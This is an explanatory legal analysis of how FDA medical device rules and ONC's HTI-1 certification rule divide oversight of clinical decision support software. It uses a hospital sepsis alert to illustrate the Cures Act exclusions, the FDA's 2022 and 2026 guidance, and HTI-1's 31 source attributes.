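# The boundary between ONC's HTI-1 rule and FDA regulation of clinical decision support software

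## The two agencies and the 2016 Cures Act exclusions

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient to help them decide on care. Two agencies in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) have written rules for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some CDS software as a medical device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health records software. ONC's HTI-1 rule of January 2024 required developers of certified products to disclose how they built and tested the predictive tools they supply.

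Both ONC and the FDA might claim authority over a sepsis alert. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early, so many hospitals run an alert inside their electronic records system. The alert computes a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other chart entries, and warns a nurse or doctor when the score crosses a threshold. The records system is largely outside the FDA's reach, but ONC's rules apply to it if the developer has obtained certification. The alert itself may or may not be a medical device, depending on the 2016 Cures Act and how the FDA interprets it.

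Both agencies changed their rules in 2026, without any change to the 2016 statute. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA replaced its September 2022 guidance on decision support with a revised version on 6 January. In October, ONC issued its HTI-5 final rule, which removes HTI-1's disclosure requirements, reportedly effective 28 December 2026.

### What each agency can do

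The FDA's authority begins with the definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A device is an instrument, machine or similar article, including any part or accessory, intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Because the definition depends on intended use, a program that runs a calculation on a blood test can be a device if its maker offers it for detecting disease, but not if its maker offers it for billing. The FDA infers intent from the maker's labels and advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale.

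A device maker's obligations then depend on the device's risk. The *FDASIA Health IT Report* (2014), by the FDA, ONC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), summarises the three classes. Class I devices carry low risk and mostly skip review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate or well-understood risks and usually need review. For most of them this means a "clearance", in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III devices carry high or poorly understood risks and need full premarket approval. By the report's figures, about half of all devices reached the market with no premarket review. After sale, the U.S. Code's *Records and reports on devices* requires manufacturers and importers to keep records and to report to the FDA, including when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious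 injury.

ONC was created by executive order in 2004, and Congress established it in statute in 2009. It writes certification criteria, which the law firm Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) describes as functional requirements, and private bodies that ONC authorises test products against them. A certificate means that the software has the capabilities the criteria describe, not that ONC has judged it safe or its predictions accurate, so a properly certified product can contain a sepsis model that performs badly.

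Certification is voluntary for developers, but Medicare makes it hard to do without. Hospitals that do not show they use certified records technology receive a smaller annual increase in their Medicare payments, and many doctors' use of it counts towards a score that raises or lowers their payments. As a result, nearly all hospitals use certified products. These products support care at more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to an HHS release reprinted in Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. HHS has also published ONC certification policy in a Medicare payment rule, the hospital payment rule for fiscal year 2026, according to *HHS ASTP/ONC Finalizes New Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* from AAMC, the association of US medical colleges.

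The difference matters most when a developer breaks the rules. If a company sells a device without the clearance it needs, or hides reports of injuries, the FDA can send a warning letter, order a recall where the danger is serious, or ban a type of device outright. It can also go to court for seizure, an injunction or criminal penalties. ONC cannot take software off the market, but it can demand a corrective plan, suspend or withdraw a certificate, and bar the developer from certifying anything further. A hospital could lawfully keep running the decertified product, though Medicare could eventually reduce its payments for not using certified technology.

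That is a serious commercial threat to a health records company, which may be why ONC has seldom needed anything stronger. But it applies to the whole product, so it is poorly suited to correcting a single bad alert. ONC can also choose not to use it. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability (HTI-5)* reports that, with the HTI-5 proposal, ONC decided to forgo "direct review", its power to investigate noncompliance itself, where the only failing concerned HTI-1's compliance date of 1 January 2026.

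The same office appears in these documents as both ONC and ASTP/ONC. In July 2024 HHS put the title "Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy" in front of the office's existing name and shortened the result to ASTP/ONC. The new name was still in use when HHS (2025) announced the HTI-5 proposal in December 2025, and the proposed rule's original title included "ASTP/ONC Deregulatory Actions". By October 2026 the office had returned to its old name, and ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* page refers only to ONC.

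### How the agencies first divided the field

The two agencies had to work out early on who would look after what. In 2012 Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act (FDASIA), which told the FDA to consult ONC and the FCC and propose a framework for health IT that would follow risk, protect patients and avoid duplicate regulation. The three published their answer in April 2014. Their premise was that risk comes from what software does, whatever hardware it runs on and whatever its maker calls it. They sorted functions into three groups:

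- Administrative functions, such as billing, scheduling and claims processing, posed little or no risk to patients and needed no further oversight.
- Health management functions included order entry, access to test results, medication management and "most clinical decision support". The agencies judged the risk generally low compared with the benefit. Even where such a function met the legal definition of a device, the FDA did not intend to focus its oversight on it.
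- Medical device functions included software that helps detect disease in images, remote display of live alarms from bedside monitors, and the planning and control of robotic surgery. The FDA would concentrate here.

A sepsis alert that worked from chart entries would probably have fallen into the health management group, while one that processed a bedside monitor's live signal would have been much closer to the device group. The agencies admitted that any such grouping would be imperfect and that a single records system could contain functions of all three kinds. A working group of 28 outside members that advised the agencies had tried a risk matrix on several kinds of software and found complex functions hard to categorise because so much depended on context. It also wanted a way to track injuries and near misses involving unregulated software. The agencies proposed a public-private Health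 IT Safety Center where interested parties could work together on safety, and called for no new areas of FDA oversight.

The report was not binding. Software in the health management group that met the device definition was still legally a device, but the FDA said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against it. This is an early instance of what the FDA calls enforcement discretion. The agency could later have reversed that choice.

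### What Congress took out of the device definition

In December 2016 Congress made part of that arrangement permanent. Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act added a new section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, now in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. It removes five kinds of software function from the definition of a device:

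1. Administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing, scheduling, inventory and population health management.
2. Maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, as long as the function is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease.
3. Serving as electronic patient records, on three conditions.
4. Transferring, storing, converting or displaying laboratory results and other device data, unless the function is intended to interpret or analyse them.
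5. Decision support for health care professionals that meets four criteria.

Some of the Cures Act's wording comes almost directly from the 2014 report. Both list "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness" as an administrative function, so prediction alone does not make software a device. A model that forecasts a hospital's costs from old claims is excluded from the device definition, but one that predicts sepsis in a patient has to qualify for exclusion on other grounds.

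Under FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019), the lifestyle exclusion applies only to software, not hardware, and only if the maker does not connect its claims to a disease. Acceptable claims include weight management, fitness, relaxation and sleep. Under the same guidance, even simple analysis can take laboratory software outside the exclusion for laboratory data. A laboratory system that stores and displays results is not a device, but a function in that system that analyses device data and flags a value as out of range still is.

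The patient-records exclusion links the two agencies' rules because it depends partly on ONC certification. It covers records that serve the purpose of a paper chart by transferring, storing, converting or displaying information. Three conditions apply. Health care professionals, or people working under their supervision, must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The records must be part of health IT certified through ONC's program under section 3001(c)(5) of the Public Health Service Act. Finally, the function must not be intended to interpret or analyse patient records, including images, to diagnose, prevent or treat disease.

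The second condition means that a certification program Congress left voluntary helps determine what counts as a medical device. A developer that skips certification cannot use this exclusion and has to rely on another one or on the FDA's enforcement discretion. The exclusion applies regardless of what certification involves. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page on the HTI-5 proposal describes a plan to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria. This would reduce the testing required for certification without changing the scope of the exclusion.

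The sepsis alert fails the third condition. The chart that holds a patient's temperature and white cell count can be excluded from the device definition, but an alert that combines those values into a warning interprets the record to detect disease. ONC certification doesn't change that, so the alert can be excluded only if it qualifies for the decision support exclusion.

One product can contain both device functions and functions excluded from the device definition. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA may not regulate an excluded function as a device, but it may consider how that function affects the device function when assessing the latter. For example, if a chart passed outdated laboratory values to an alert that was a device, the FDA could take that into account in reviewing the alert, but it could not review the chart separately.

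### Bringing excluded software back

The exclusions are not absolute. HHS, which in practice means the FDA, can return a function to the device definition if it finds that use of the function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". It has to publish a proposed order in the Federal Register with its reasoning and evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment, and then issue a final order naming the function. In making the finding it must consider:

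- how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed to perform as intended
- how far the software is meant to support a professional's clinical judgment
- whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the information or recommendation
- who will use the software, and in what setting

This power covers software for patient records, data display and decision support, but not administrative or lifestyle software. A footnote in the FDA's 2019 guidance describes it as covering the first four exclusions, which conflicts with the statute, and the statute takes precedence.

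The FDA has a second route to regulating excluded software, because nothing in section 520(o) limits its authority over software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest-risk class. The section requires no notice or comment procedure for using that authority. The law firm Akin Gump's *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (January 2017) concluded that the exclusions largely matched existing FDA policy, that the agency had kept several ways of regulating excluded software, and that it could still regulate many decision support functions as devices.

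The first route is weak in practice because the FDA may lack the evidence it needs to make a finding. Device makers must report injuries to the agency, but companies whose software is not a device have no such duty. As a partial remedy, Congress told HHS to publish a report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded functions, after consulting the department's health IT offices. FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2022) is one of these. Because the reports are infrequent and rely on whatever information the department has, they are a poor substitute for mandatory reporting.

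### The four criteria for decision support

For most clinical alerts the exclusion that matters is the fifth. The FDA calls software that qualifies "Non-Device CDS", and counts computerised alerts and reminders among the tools that are decision support in the first place, as the FDA (2026) sets out in its current guidance. To fall outside the device definition, a function must meet all four of these criteria:

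1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a laboratory test, for example), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
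4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them to make a diagnosis or treatment decision about an individual patient.

Section 520(o) does not define "pattern" or specify how much of a model's workings a doctor must be able to see for the review to count as independent. Congress left both points to the FDA, and they are the ones most likely to decide whether a sepsis alert built on a statistical model is excluded from the definition of a device.

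## When the FDA treats decision support software as a medical device

The FDA has addressed both points in guidance, which explains how the agency reads the statute but creates no legally enforceable duties. It published a draft in 2019 and a final version in September 2022, which it replaced on 6 January 2026. The current text, dated 29 January, makes one small correction to the 6 January version. A developer may reject the FDA's reading, but the agency may then treat its product as an unauthorised device.

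Software that fails any of the four criteria is a device, but the FDA may still use enforcement discretion and choose not to enforce device requirements. That can spare a developer as much work as exclusion from the device definition would, though the FDA can withdraw it without a change to the statute.

### Images, signals and patterns

Software fails the first criterion if it works directly on medical images, or on signals or patterns from tests and monitoring equipment. The FDA (2022) read these terms broadly. An image taken for a non-medical purpose counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical one. Signals include the raw electrical response inside a laboratory analyser and the output of electrocardiogram (ECG) leads. A pattern means "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" of a signal, which covers ECG waveforms, genetic sequences and the series of readings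 from a continuous glucose monitor.

For health records, the most important term is "pattern", because a chart may hold dozens of readings of the same vital sign. In 2026 the FDA added that point-in-time measurements, such as routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters, generally do not form a pattern by themselves. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes this as more a clarification than a change, because the FDA had already recognised a continuum between single and continuous samples.

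The FDA's examples leave this criterion somewhat unclear. Software that reads a radiologist's report of low bone density and lists follow-up options meets it, because the software works from the written findings rather than the scan. Software that analyses hourly heart rate and blood oxygen readings to spot a deteriorating patient fails, even if it takes the readings from the health record. Daily readings seem to be acceptable. The FDA does class software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily heart rate and blood pressure as a device, but for a different reason. Yet a series of blood tests for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, counts as a pattern when software analyses it over 24 hours, even though the series could be only a few tests. A sepsis model that follows vital signs hour by hour would probably fail this criterion, while one that uses only the latest value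 of each might pass.

### Medical information about a patient

The second criterion limits software to medical information, either about the patient or general. In 2022 the FDA limited patient information to the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients, meaning that its relevance to the decision is "well understood and accepted". Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer for an industry coalition, objected that this limit was narrower than Congress intended, according to RAPS's *Legal expert*.

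The 2026 version relaxes the test. Information can now qualify even if clinicians do not commonly discuss it, as long as well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance and its meaning is clear in context. Such sources include peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and textbooks. A single glucose result from a laboratory qualifies, but the stream from a continuous glucose monitor does not, because the FDA treats it as a pattern.

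This still leaves a problem for statistical models, which may give weight to variables that no guideline mentions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA does not address tools built on novel data sources or emerging evidence.

### Recommendations to a health professional

Under the third criterion, software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients or their caregivers fails it. So does software that gives what the FDA, in both versions, calls a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". The FDA thinks such software directs the professional's judgment instead of supporting it. Software that gives a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, meets the criterion, but software that uses a radiologist's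 score to indicate whether to start a particular drug after a suspected stroke does not.

In 2022 the FDA was strict about three kinds of output, and its position has changed on two of them:

| Output | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific diagnosis or treatment | Device | Still a device, but under enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria |
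| Risk score for a named disease | Device | No general rule; the FDA gives examples of scores under enforcement discretion |
| Alert for a time-critical decision | Device | Device, with no enforcement discretion |

The FDA's 2022 position on single outputs required developers to show a list of options even when only one made sense. Under the new policy, software may recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. The policy does not cover software that shows only one antibiotic when several would be reasonable. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how developers should decide what is "clinically appropriate". Cooley describes single-recommendation software as potentially "non-device", which goes further than the FDA's general statement. One narrow case does seem to have left the device definition altogether. The FDA's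 list of Non-Device CDS now includes software that identifies a patient as belonging to the population for which a chemotherapy drug is approved. In 2022, the FDA had classed software that picked out a specific chemotherapy drug as a device.

The 2022 guidance explicitly classified a risk probability or score for a specific disease as a specific output, along with information that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one. The FDA has deleted that statement but has not stated the opposite. Its examples of enforcement discretion now include two risk tools that are still legally devices. One scores the risk of future cardiovascular events based on weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The other estimates the risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

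The cardiovascular score loses this protection if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or if it uses genetic variants with no established relevance. The FDA gives no cut-off between 24 hours and 90 days, so a developer whose model predicts events over the next week has little guidance. The agency also dropped a 2022 example that classed software for identifying possible opioid addiction as a device, but did not say how it now classifies such software.

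The FDA still treats time-critical alerts as devices, but its reasoning has changed. Under the 2022 guidance, they failed both this criterion and the one on independent review. The FDA has since removed urgency from its general account of recommendations, and now relies mainly on the argument that a professional in a hurry has no time for independent review. These alerts don't qualify for enforcement discretion either, because it covers only software that passes the independent review criterion. In both versions of the guidance, the FDA lists as a device any software that analyses patient information to detect "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional, so it considers the hospital sepsis alert a device.

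The FDA has never defined "time-critical". Cooley gives "within 24 hours" as an example of an immediate response, but the figure appears to come from the cardiovascular example, where it describes how far ahead the software predicts, not how quickly a doctor must act.

### Automation bias

The FDA based its 2022 position largely on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on advice from an automated system. A doctor may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the software gave no warning. The FDA argued that this bias is more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list, because the user has less reason to consider alternatives, and when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to check. The 2026 version keeps the argument about urgency, drops the one about single answers, and moves the discussion to the independent review criterion.

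Over-reliance fits better under the part of the statute about whether the professional is meant to "rely primarily" on the software. The words "supporting or providing recommendations" do not refer to over-reliance.

The evidence is thin, however. Both versions cite only one source on automation bias, a 2004 conference paper by M.L. Cummings from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley objects that it predates widespread smartphone use. Its field is probably a bigger problem than its age, since an aerospace paper is weak evidence of how nurses and doctors respond to alerts on a ward.

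### What the professional must be able to review

To let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, as the fourth criterion requires, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the intended use, including the intended users and patients
- the input data, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they need to be
- the general approach behind the recommendations, such as an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning
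- the data behind the algorithm, so that a professional can judge whether they represent the local patients and whether the developer kept development and validation data separate
- the results of clinical validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable
- known limits for the particular patient, such as missing or corrupted inputs

A developer can use another method if it achieves the same result. HTI-1's source attributes cover similar information, but they are a requirement for certified products.

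In 2022 the FDA asked for a summary of the software's "logic or methods", even if the software was complex or proprietary. In its revised guidance, the FDA asks for a summary of the "general approach", which "could include" the logic or methods, at a level of detail that suits the user. It also advises developers not to overload users with information. *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, published by Medmarc, an insurer of device makers, suggests that the revision will help developers of machine learning tools, who may have struggled to explain an algorithm's logic on a label.

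The FDA's examples help clarify what is enough. In one example that passes, the software lists treatment options for kidney failure, names the guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match them, and indicates whether any expected data were missing.

The FDA treats one tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a medical device, although its use is not urgent and its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The developer disclosed the tool's purpose, users, patient population and overall performance, but professionals cannot tell which parts of the record it used, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

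It is less clear whether an opaque model, one whose internal calculations a health care professional cannot follow, can meet this criterion. The FDA does not rule it out, since it includes "AI/ML techniques" among the possible approaches and does not ask developers to make every calculation intelligible. But the mammography example suggests that the professional needs to know what drove the recommendation for the particular patient, as well as how the model works in general. Some techniques estimate this after the model has run, but the FDA does not specify whether such an estimate is enough. The three worked examples that pass all rely on something the professional can look up or compare: practice guidelines, clinical studies, or a group of similar patients. A risk score with no explanation would almost certainly fail. A developer could reasonably argue that a well-documented, non-urgent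 score showing its main contributing factors should pass, but the FDA has given no example that settles the question.

### Was the 2022 guidance narrower than the statute?

Much of the FDA's 2022 interpretation was new. The 2019 draft guidance had used an international framework distinguishing software that "informs" clinical management from software that "drives" it. The FDA abandoned that approach in the final version, according to Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device?* (2022). Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* concluded that various functions eligible for exclusion under the draft no longer qualified.

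In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, the industry group that Thompson represents, petitioned the FDA to withdraw its 2022 guidance. Al-Faruque (2023) reports in *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* that the coalition accused the agency of an "end run around" the Cures Act. The coalition had lobbied for the Act's exclusion on the principle that the FDA should not regulate "suitably transparent" software. It argued that if doctors can see how the software reached its recommendation and draw their own conclusions, any mistake they make is a matter for state medical boards. According to MedTech Dive, it wanted the FDA to accept that software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency does not automatically make software a device. Some developers, including Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, found the guidance's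 clarity helpful.

BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal* reports that the law professor Barbara Evans filed a second petition, which argued that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment. The former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb raised a more practical objection in RAPS's *Gottlieb*, warning that the FDA's position could impede or block the integration of advanced analytical tools into health records systems, where they might be most useful.

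Senator Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the Senate health committee, took up the complaint in an April 2024 letter (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). He wrote that the FDA had ignored a directive from Congress and raised no specific safety concerns that would justify wider oversight. He also objected to its use of guidance instead of formal rulemaking. He asked the agency about the evidence it had reviewed on automation bias, any reports of harm, and its contact with ONC.

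In its 2022 guidance, the FDA argued that software that gives one specific answer or prompts urgent action substitutes for a professional's judgment and so does not "support" it. The agency reaffirmed this position in a set of questions and answers in December 2024, according to Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*.

The critics have the better case on single recommendations and risk scores. The statute does not mention a list of options, and Covington observes that the FDA appeared to rely heavily on the plural "recommendations". Their case on urgent alerts is weaker, because the statute requires a chance to review the basis for a recommendation, and a nurse answering an alarm may not get one. Still, doctors routinely make urgent decisions, and they could check a simple rule quickly.

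Cassidy also complained that the FDA had not shown the software was "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". That is the test for bringing excluded software back under regulation, and in the FDA's view this software was never excluded. But if the FDA reads the exclusion too narrowly, the guidance lets the agency regulate excluded software without the findings and public notice that Congress required.

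### Deregulation or clarification

Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Some lawyers agreed that it was deregulatory. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls it, together with other FDA changes that week, a "significant shift". Gonzalez and Newberger also see a push towards deregulation, but they ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since inadequately validated risk scores could harm patients. Covington finds no "fundamental deregulatory shift", and Cooley calls the changes incremental.

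The right reading depends on the product. A developer with a long-range cardiovascular risk score may now be able to sell it without FDA review, which is real deregulation. Almost nothing has changed for a sepsis alert. The FDA has changed its enforcement policy more than its interpretation of the statute, and Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the agency did not accept that single recommendations meet the third criterion. Because it did not, the agency can still choose to regulate them later.

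The FDA issued the revision without a draft or a comment period, which Covington considers unusual for changes of this size. The 2022 version drew complaints about bypassing rulemaking, but it had followed a public draft. The FDA's guidance page, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), invites comments at any time, but Covington warns that the agency may not act on them until it next revises the document.

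Makary also announced in January that the FDA was developing a "new regulatory framework for AI", according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Adapts with the Times on Digital Health* (2026). He left the agency in May, as Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026) reports, and the framework has not yet appeared. The closest thing to it is a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which the FDA (2026) released on 18 August under Acting Commissioner Kyle Diamantas. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) explains that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions for the public.

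The paper proposes to match oversight to a device's autonomy and clinical significance. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, it also suggests a "competency assessment" before sale, loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. In one of them, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the agency not to extend the framework to software outside the statutory definition of a device. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA was still planning to develop a policy in early November. For now, developers of AI decision support have to work from the January guidance, which barely mentions AI.

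## What the HTI-1 rule required and how ONC aligned it with FDA policy

HTI-1's disclosure duties built on an older, much simpler requirement. ONC explains in the final rule that certified records software has had to include decision support since 2010, because Congress made it part of the definition of a qualified electronic health record. In 2012, ONC added that the software must display the source or citation behind its advice. A citation is useful for a reminder based on a practice guideline but is little help in judging a statistical model.

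ONC proposed new requirements in April 2023 and published the final rule on 9 January 2024. The certification criterion at 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11) replaced the old one on 1 January 2025 and formally stays in force until HTI-5 takes effect.

### What counts as a predictive DSI

ONC calls decision support within certified health IT a decision support intervention (DSI). Under the rule, a predictive DSI is technology that uses an algorithm or model to help people make decisions. The algorithm or model must "derive relationships from training data", and its output must be a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis.

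The training data requirement is the most important part of the definition, because it separates models that learn from data from software that follows rules written by people. The technique can be simple, as in ONC's example of models that predict sepsis, hospital readmission or suicide attempts, which often use logistic regression, a standard statistical method. A body mass index calculator is not a predictive DSI, because its formula does not come from training data. A children's growth chart is not one either, because it uses national data only to describe how a single measurement, such as weight, is distributed.

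The rule covers large language models if they support decisions. That includes models that draft clinical notes, since the clinician has to decide what to put in the record. ONC excluded unsupervised models, which look for similarities in data without a known outcome to predict, because it would be hard to assess their accuracy or fairness. This exclusion doesn't apply to language models because they mostly learn by predicting the next word in a text, and a developer can check the prediction against the actual word.

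ONC declined requests from several commenters to limit the definition of a predictive DSI to clinical or medical decisions, so a model that schedules appointments or suggests billing codes can qualify.

An evidence-based DSI follows rules set in advance. ONC limited the category to non-predictive decision support that the software actively presents to users in their clinical work and that relates to a patient's care. One example is a rule that recommends a follow-up appointment within 12 weeks, in line with guidance from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on preventive care.

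A sepsis alert is a predictive DSI if its developer trained the model on past patients' records. If the alert instead uses the SOFA score, an index of organ failure that experts devised by consensus, it is probably an evidence-based DSI. The FDA would treat both alerts as devices.

The FDA's device definition depends on what the maker intends the product to do, while ONC's definition depends on how the tool works. ONC's rule applies only to tools in certified health IT. The April 2023 proposal referred to technology "intended to support decision-making", but the final version dropped the word "intended". ONC said the new wording was more exacting but not markedly different. Still, a developer's marketing claims matter much less under ONC's definition than under the FDA's.

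ONC also declined to set a risk threshold. Commenters had suggested that it regulate only "high-risk" tools, or at least exempt administrative ones. ONC replied that risk levels are hard to define for tools that may affect millions of people indirectly, and cited research on racial bias in appointment-scheduling models as evidence that administrative tools can harm patients. Without a threshold, the definition is easier to apply than the FDA's four criteria, but it treats a scheduling model and a sepsis model alike.

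### The 31 source attributes

For each predictive DSI that it supplied, a developer had to describe 31 source attributes in plain language. The regulation, which ONC reprints in its certification guide *Decision support interventions*, arranges them in nine groups:

- **Details and output (4):** the developer's name and contact details, who funded the technical work, what value the tool produces, and whether that is a prediction, a recommendation or something else.
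- **Purpose (4):** the intended use, patients and users, and whether the tool is meant to inform, augment or replace clinical management.
- **Cautions (2):** the tasks, settings or populations for which users should avoid the tool, and its known risks and limitations.
- **Development and inputs (4):** who was included in the training data, which demographic and social variables the model uses, how representative the data are, and how relevant they are to the setting where the tool will run.
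- **Fairness in development (2):** how the developer tried to make the output fair and to reduce bias.
- **External validation (4):** who tested the tool on data from another source, where, on which patients and how.
- **Performance (5):** measures of validity and fairness in the developer's own test data and in external data, and references to any studies of whether the tool improved outcomes such as mortality or length of stay.
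- **Monitoring (4):** how and how often someone checks the tool's validity and fairness over time, and the results in local data.
- **Updates (2):** how often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance.

A hospital could learn from these attributes that the developer of a sepsis model had trained it on data from adults at large teaching hospitals and advised against using it for children. A hospital with mostly rural patients could then ask for local testing before putting the model into use.

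The rule required developers to disclose whether a model used any of nine kinds of patient information: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and health status assessments. It did not require a full list of clinical inputs, so a developer could comply without disclosing whether a sepsis model used white cell counts. A later version of *Decision support interventions* cites Executive Order 14168, on the federal definition of sex, and narrows what products must demonstrate under the data standard that defines the nine kinds of information.

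The other gap was that, if information was unavailable for any of 11 of the 31 attributes, the product only had to indicate that. These 11 included everything on external validation and the studies of patient outcomes. A developer that had never tested its sepsis model outside the hospitals that supplied the training data could therefore comply by marking external validation "not available." A hospital would still learn from that entry that the information was missing, which a sales brochure might not mention.

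Evidence-based DSIs had a shorter list of 13 attributes. Four covered the citation, developer, funding source and release dates, and the other nine covered the same patient information as for predictive tools.

### Who could see the attributes

Certified products had to let "a limited set of identified users" read the attributes, change them and add new ones. A hospital could therefore record how a model had performed on its own patients. The regulation did not require anyone to read the attributes, or require that every nurse or doctor who received an alert could open them, although ONC predicted that users would have easy access to them at the point of care.

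HTI-1 also required that users of evidence-based DSIs be able to send feedback on the advice, and that hospitals be able to export and analyse this feedback together with the action the user took. ONC had proposed this in 2015 but dropped it after commenters said records systems already offered such tools. Later research found that few did. Many commenters on the 2023 proposal worried that recording the "action taken" would reduce decision support to yes-or-no prompts, and ONC decided not to require feedback tools for predictive DSIs.

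### Intervention risk management

Developers also had to manage the risks of each predictive DSI they supplied. HTI-1 called this duty intervention risk management and divided it into three practices. Risk analysis required the developer to consider possible harms related to eight characteristics: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. Risk mitigation required steps to reduce the risks the developer found. Governance required policies and controls for the tool, including for how the developer acquired, managed and used data.

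The developer had to publish a summary of these practices and give the private body that certified its product a link to it. Unlike the source attributes, which only certain users of the product could see, the summary was open to patients, researchers and competitors. From 2025 developers also had to keep the attributes, the practices and the summary up to date.

The regulation did not specify how much a developer had to reduce a risk or what level of risk was acceptable. ONC wanted users to be able to judge whether a tool was "fair, appropriate, valid, effective, and safe" (FAVES), but it set no minimum for any of these qualities. ONC considered thresholds premature because researchers and industry groups had not agreed on how to measure these qualities. A sepsis model that missed half of all cases could meet the criterion if its developer reported the figure accurately and followed the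 risk management practices.

Some commenters thought this too weak, and one objected that the rule did not require developers to test their tools for equity across patient groups. ONC answered that the attributes would let users see whether a developer had done such testing. This relies on hospitals having staff who can interpret measures of validity and fairness, and being willing to reject a tool that comes with their records system. Small rural hospitals may lack such staff, though large academic hospitals may well have them.

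### Full duties only for tools the developer supplied

The most important limit on the rule concerned who supplied the tool. The April 2023 proposal would have required a developer to attest whether its product "enables or interfaces with" predictive DSIs. A "yes" would have triggered the duties on attributes and risk management, so a single customer could have changed a developer's legal duties by connecting a tool without telling the developer. Developers objected that they often could not know which tools their customers had connected, and that they had no contract with the makers of many third-party apps.

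ONC accepted the objection and dropped the attestation. In the final rule, the full duties applied only to predictive tools "supplied by the health IT developer as part of its Health IT Module" (the certified product). A tool counted as supplied if the developer offered it to customers as part of the product, even if another company had built it. ONC's examples include LACE+, a publicly available index for predicting readmission, and another company's language model. Tools built by a developer's subsidiary counted as the developer's own.

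Hospitals' own tools and those they bought separately did not count, even if the tools ran on data from the certified product and their output appeared there during a clinician's work. For these tools, the developer only had to provide the technical means to switch them on and fields for recording their source attributes. HTI-1 did not require the developer, the hospital, or the outside vendor to fill in those fields.

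So the same sepsis model could come with 31 completed attributes or none. A records company that included the model in its product had to describe it and manage its risks, but a hospital that bought it directly from a start-up had to negotiate for the information itself. The limit was fair to developers, who cannot vouch for software they did not choose, but it left out many of the tools that clinicians see in their records systems. ONC thought that attributes could also be useful for hospital-built tools, since clinicians may use these without knowing how their colleagues developed or evaluated them.

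The narrower scope also weakened some commenters' legal objection that ONC had no authority over uncertified software that merely connects to a certified product. ONC defended its authority, arguing that Congress had included decision support in the definition of an electronic health record without specific limits, but the final rule placed its duties on certified developers and the products they submit for certification.

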